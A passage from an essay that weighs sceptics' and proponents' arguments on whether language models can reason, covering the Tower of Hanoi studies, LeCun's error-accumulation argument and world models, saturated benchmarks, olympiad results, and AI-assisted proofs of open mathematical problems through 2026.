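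Many people would also fail with eight disks, and Marcus himself called this the weakness in Apple's argument. He replied that people invented computers to do long, tedious procedures without mistakes, and that we should expect fewer mistakes from a machine with gigabytes of memory than from a person. Like Kambhampati's demand for guarantees, his argument is a good reason to want reliable systems but a poor test of whether they can reason.

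### Does writing code vindicate Marcus?

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that letting a model use one is like letting a student use software in a calculus exam.

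Marcus used the exam comparison too, but also called the result "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic. These responses are hard to reconcile. If the models were only recalling a familiar program, their success is little evidence of what hybrid systems can do, but if they understood the puzzle well enough to write the program, it is harder to argue that they can't reason about it.

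Some readers accused Marcus of retreating from the claim that LLMs are the wrong approach to the much weaker one that they benefit from tools. His earlier writing is partial evidence against this. In 2018 he described deep learning as one tool among many, and *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) argued for hybrids less than two months before o1. Some of his opponents had also claimed that networks would need no help. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything" (quoted in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*).

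But the accusation is partly fair. Marcus had usually described hybrids in which symbolic methods help with the planning and reasoning. When an LLM writes a program, the network works out what to do and the symbolic part runs the program. If that counts as a neurosymbolic system, the success of such systems is weak evidence about whether networks can reason.

A robotics study from Tufts University is closer to what Marcus originally proposed. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports that a neural network combined with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time on a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, against 34% for the best purely neural robot controller. The hybrid also succeeded 78% of the time on a four-block version it had not been trained on, which the neural controllers never completed. Marcus acknowledges that its designers built it for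 this task, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task needs.

By autumn 2026 the argument had moved to mathematics. In October, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, with no generality. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he stressed that Alpöge had provided guidance over several months and that the work had used Lean and its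 library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which he thought did not generalize to much else.

Marcus is right that medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean. But a proof checker can only accept or reject a proof, so Alpöge and Claude still had to find it. It is also hard to see how the solution to an open problem could lie within the training distribution, unless the distribution includes any new combination of familiar steps. More generally, outsiders do not know exactly what a model trained on, so Marcus's supporters can describe any success as inside the distribution and any failure as outside it.

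The most useful tests control for familiarity, as Kambhampati's disguised block problems do. The o1-preview results on these problems support a weaker version of Marcus's claim, that models do worse as problems become less familiar but can still solve some of them.

### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models, which he has used in talks since 2023, is a short calculation. Suppose that each token has an independent probability $e$ of being a mistake that takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

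$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of $e = 1\%$ per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens only about 0.004% of the time. Lowering $e$ slows the decline, but at any constant error rate above zero, the chance of a correct answer still approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

The formula assumes that any mistake makes the final answer wrong, but a model can sometimes correct its mistakes. If it corrects a fraction $c$ of them, the rate of lasting mistakes falls to $e(1-c)$. With $e = 1\%$ and 90% of mistakes corrected, the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises from 0.004% to 37%. With 99% corrected, it rises to 90%. The chance still declines exponentially with length for any fixed correction rate, but the decline can be slow enough to matter only for answers far longer than people need. The formula also assumes that mistakes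 are independent, but a model that has just found a contradiction may check its later steps more carefully, and one that has misread the question may get everything after that wrong.

R1 is strong evidence against the simple version of the argument. Its traces contain corrections, and R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers grew longer. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, it makes a mistake it doesn't correct about once every 45,000 tokens, so either its mistakes are extremely rare or it corrects nearly all of them.

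LeCun's calculation describes a real problem when mistakes go uncorrected. In the Tower of Hanoi, a single illegal move spoils the solution. *LEAD* (2026), which tests models on this puzzle with the strategy supplied and no tools, calls the problem a "no-recovery bottleneck". It still affects newer models to some degree. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds in which each event must cause the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones, although its performance was comparatively stable when the model worked through OpenAI's coding tool.

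A long mathematical proof should be the worst case for LeCun's formula, since one false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. Marcus says the Riemann proof is 250,000 pages long. Lean makes a proof of that length feasible because it identifies steps that do not follow, so a person or model can repair them. The symbolic checker that Marcus emphasizes is therefore also a good answer to LeCun's argument.

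### Search in a model of the world

LeCun also has a more basic objection that does not depend on the formula. He thinks reasoning is a search through the possible consequences of actions and therefore requires a world model. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain that a world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A system with a world model can try out sequences of actions internally and choose the sequence that leads to its goal.

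Video is a natural source for learning such a model, but predicting every pixel does not work well because much of what happens is unpredictable. In LeCun's example, a pen stands upright on someone's hand, and anyone can predict that it will fall when released, but not in which direction. His alternative, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), learns an abstract description of each scene and predicts the next description, leaving out unpredictable details.

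LeCun said that there is "no search in a pure LLM". He accepts that some newer systems do search, with an LLM writing many candidate answers and a second network picking the best, but he no longer considers them pure LLMs. This description fits OpenAI's test in which o1 chose among 1,000 answers, but not R1, which searches within a single chain of thought. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he called chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way" of making autoregressive systems approximate reasoning. It may well be inefficient, but that doesn't stop it from being a method of reasoning.

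LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to found AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he left because Meta had drawn his research group into short-term work on its language models and was discussing limits on publication. LeCun held his views on LLMs long before he founded AMI, but he now has a financial interest in those views, as does Gamble's firm, which has invested in the company.

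### Reasoning in text and acting in the physical world

LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is itself a kind of reasoning. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that LLMs excel at such tasks but that most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself under all conditions.

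With these exceptions, the mathematical results of 2026 do not contradict his current position, but they do count against the error argument, which made no exception for mathematics. There is also evidence against his claim that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude models used programs they had written to make such predictions, and GPT-6 Astra would have struggled to play as efficiently as it did without making them. LeCun could reply that these games consist of colored cells and a few permitted actions, which makes them much more like symbols than like a kitchen.

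The evidence on text therefore has little bearing on his claim about the physical world. To support that claim, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 58 million seconds. With two million optic nerve fibers each carrying one byte per second, the child has received roughly $10^{14}$ bytes of visual data, about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. The estimate shows how much data text leaves out, but it doesn't show how much of that data a mind needs. Visual data is highly repetitive, and people born blind learn to reason and find their way around without it.

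The evidence for LeCun's alternative is still mixed. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model represented the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. A better representation should help with planning but doesn't guarantee good plans. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a planning test in which a robot arm had to solve a real four-disk Tower of Hanoi. V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA model from Meta, did poorly because its errors accumulated as it predicted further ahead, much as LeCun had said would happen to LLMs. A different world model completed the puzzle by piecing together moves it had already observed.

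## The proponents' case, from saturated benchmarks to the Mathematical Olympiad

Proponents of language models also changed their position after o1. Until then, the main way to improve a model had been to pretrain a bigger network on more text, teaching it to predict the next token. In July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whose team had built a model that could solve olympiad problems, attributed its success to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", in a thread reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. His colleague Noam Brown added that o1 had thought for seconds, while this model "thinks for hours".

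The change brought proponents closer to Chollet, who had argued that scaling up the earlier approach would not be enough. But pretraining still mattered. R1-Zero started from a base model that could already solve some of the problems, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited the new model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". LeCun thought the new approach was no better than the old one. In *EP20*, a podcast from December 2025, he said that trying to reach superintelligence by training LLMs on more synthetic data and inventing "new tweaks on RL" was "just never going to work".

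### What does "only imitation" predict?

The proponents' best argument doesn't require a theory of how the models work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that "a next-word prediction machine" had just produced "genuinely creative proofs" for hard, new problems. If he is right, it is unclear what we would still learn from the claim that such a machine only imitates reasoning.

The imitation claim once supported testable predictions. Kambhampati's version implied that GPT-4 would do badly on block problems with disguised names, and it did. If a model solves hard problems whose solutions were not in its training text, and anyone can check the answers, a sceptic can accept that the claim was wrong about this model or broaden the meaning of "imitation" until the claim can't be used to predict which problems the model will fail on. The broader meaning also covers most of what human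 mathematicians do. Marcus's supporters can broaden "training distribution" in much the same way.

This argument works only if the problems are new and the checking is sound. The benchmarks that proponents cited most often in 2024 gave only weak assurance that their problems were new.

### Saturated benchmarks

On the AIME, scores had already risen from 12% for GPT-4o to nearly 80% for R1. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) described the contest as approaching saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for a test to separate them. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, also rose toward saturation. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported about 51% for GPT-4o and about 77% for o1. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.0%, and the five rival and older models in OpenAI's comparison all scored between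 92% and 96%.

FrontierMath was meant to take longer to saturate than earlier benchmarks. Its problems are much harder, and its creators keep them private. When it appeared in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of them. On Tier 4, a later and still harder set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

Leaked questions can produce similar curves. Contest problems and their solutions spread across websites that end up in training text, without anyone intending to cheat. If a model has memorized the answers to 40% of a test and can solve half of the rest, it will score 70%, although it would score only 50% on new questions. Keeping the problems private, as FrontierMath does, makes leaks less likely but also makes the scores harder for outsiders to examine.

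Errors in the answer key usually lower scores. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six, including wrong reference solutions. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of every set when given four attempts per problem. The original scores had made these benchmarks look further from saturation than they were.

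### Fresh proofs in spring 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad was a better test because its six problems are new each year and require complete proofs, each worth up to seven points. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave the problems to several reasoning models within hours of the problems' release, with four attempts per problem. The graders had all been members of national olympiad teams or finalists in the selection for them.

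Of the models already available when the problems came out, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 5%, with 10.3 points out of 42. R1 got 2.0 points, and o1-pro, the most expensive model tested, got 1.2. The team later added newer models, and the best of them, an updated R1, scored 12.6.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. They called crucial steps trivial, or asserted that a pattern found in a few small cases always held. QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly found that all even numbers satisfied a condition, but then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards a model for one clearly marked answer.

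In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus saw the olympiad result as another case of the old problem of models failing outside their training distribution. He cited it alongside a coding benchmark designed to exclude leaked problems, on which scores for the hardest tasks fell to zero. But besides having newer problems, the olympiad is harder than the AIME and requires proofs, whereas every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which R1 used, does little to reward rigor. The low olympiad scores fit that explanation as well as they fit memorization.

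Rewarding good proofs instead was difficult because no program could grade them. When Petrov and colleagues tried using language models as graders, o3-mini gave QwQ's proofs 23.8 points, while human judges had given them 1.2. Van Doorn (2025) wrote in *Proof or Bluff*, on a forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean, that the results supported the view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier. He added that new techniques might still make the models significantly better.

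### Gold-medal scores in July 2025

Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for proofs written in ordinary language. The year before, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes the new Google system, and Wei's thread describes OpenAI's.

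| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Time | two sessions of 4.5 hours | within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Graders | three former IMO medalists, chosen by OpenAI | the IMO's own coordinators |
| Stated preparation | general-purpose techniques, "very little IMO-specific work" | training on proofs, a collection of good solutions, general hints |

The phrase in the last row comes from OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

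Both systems solved the first five problems and scored zero on the sixth, which was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving one square free in every row and column. Only 6 of the 630 human contestants solved it completely. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Wei said that OpenAI's model "knew" it had no correct solution. If so, that was a change from the spring, when models presented nearly every problem as solved.

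Neither company published a technical description or the cost per problem. The IMO confirmed that Google's answers were correct but did not validate the system behind them. The mathematician Terence Tao argued that such details matter because a team of students would also score much higher if it had several days, worked on each problem together, submitted only its best attempt, or quietly withdrew after a bad result. He declined to comment on any result whose method had not been made public in advance. His objection is a good reason not to rank the two systems against each other or against the students. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a language model wrote five correct proofs, since both companies published the proofs.

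### What the medals showed

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the results "awfully impressive" but doubted that the undisclosed techniques would carry over to other kinds of problems. They dismissed a prediction of AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year as "pure fantasy". The mathematician Daniel Litt was also impressed, but in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years.

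A more specific criticism came from Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Evan Chen, a coach of the American team who rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and DeepMind's specialized system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The medals were therefore little evidence of how hard a problem AI could solve. Epoch AI was impressed that each system had one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap. A model with a 60% chance of proving each problem would prove all five about 8% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would do so 59% of the time.

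Experiments with public models support this reading. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* used prompts to make a model check and revise its proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 31.6% when the team picked the best of 32 solutions, but with the checking procedure it solved five of the six problems. The model evidently had much of the ability before July, and better checking brought it out. This fits Kambhampati's advice to pair a model with a checker, although he wanted one that could guarantee correctness, which a language model can't do.

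### From contest problems to open ones

By June 2026, researchers had moved on to harder tests than the IMO. The best model correctly answered six or seven out of ten research-level questions in the second round of a project called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

AI systems were also solving problems that nobody had solved. One concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger but still sometimes occur close together. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. OpenAI published that proof with the model. In October, OpenAI released 372 papers of AI results, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has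 since used Claude to cut the Lean version of that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Litt's doubt was reasonable at the time, but the proof came only 16 months later. Marcus and Davis's forecast fared worse. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, AI could clearly solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics from around mid-May 2026, less than a year after their forecast.

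Once Lean has accepted a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they don't have to trust the author or argue about grading. If the problem was open, its solution can't have leaked into the training data. Lean-checked proofs of open problems therefore satisfy both conditions of the proponents' argument and are strong evidence that models can generalize in mathematics beyond the solutions in their training data.

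These results don't show how much a human contributed or how often the systems fail. In Alpöge's case, the human contribution was substantial. A list of 372 successes doesn't give a failure rate because it omits the number of attempts. First Proof had a fixed set of ten questions, so a score of six or seven is more informative than it may look next to the famous results.

### Fields without a proof checker

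A proof checker also helps produce results, because a model can make thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes. A doctor or a manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, and experts may disagree even then. Models in such fields have less to train on and no quick way to discard mistakes.

No program could reliably grade Olympiad proofs written in ordinary language, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. Wei said that progress on these proofs had required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", so the lack of an automatic check does not rule out progress. It is much less certain how well the same methods would work in fields with vaguer standards.

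Results in materials science give some reason for caution. Two models from the Qwen family scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older benchmark, which suggested that they were equally good and that little was left to learn. *FrontierMat* (2026), a newer test, separated them by 18.7 points. The five general-purpose models in its analysis, including GPT-6 Astra, all failed the same 129 problems, though some of those problems could have faulty answers, as in the physics benchmarks. Models also don't always succeed at tasks that can be checked automatically. Programs are easy to test, but GPT-6 Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark.

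### Easy questions, asked more than once

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested models on questions that, unlike olympiad problems, are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 of these questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The team measured how often a model was right on one try, and how often it stayed right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

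*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the test required consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues looked for failures that would seem absurd to people and kept only original questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong in four tries.

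Proponents can point out that the best models could answer essentially every question. With four tries, all five reached 100% on the exam's measure of a model's best performance, so the remaining problem is consistency. Sceptics can reply that they have been asking for consistency. A correct answer on the second try doesn't help someone automate a task unless something identifies the first answer as wrong. Kambhampati's demand for guarantees and Marcus's comparison with ordinary computers therefore apply even to a model that can prove new theorems.

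Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, since a model that has misread a picture can reason flawlessly from the wrong description. The exam is therefore weak evidence that models can't reason, but better evidence for LeCun's view that skill with symbols doesn't bring an equal grasp of the visible world. Epoch AI had noticed something similar at the 2025 Olympiad. On the easiest problem, a person can see that removing one line from a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.
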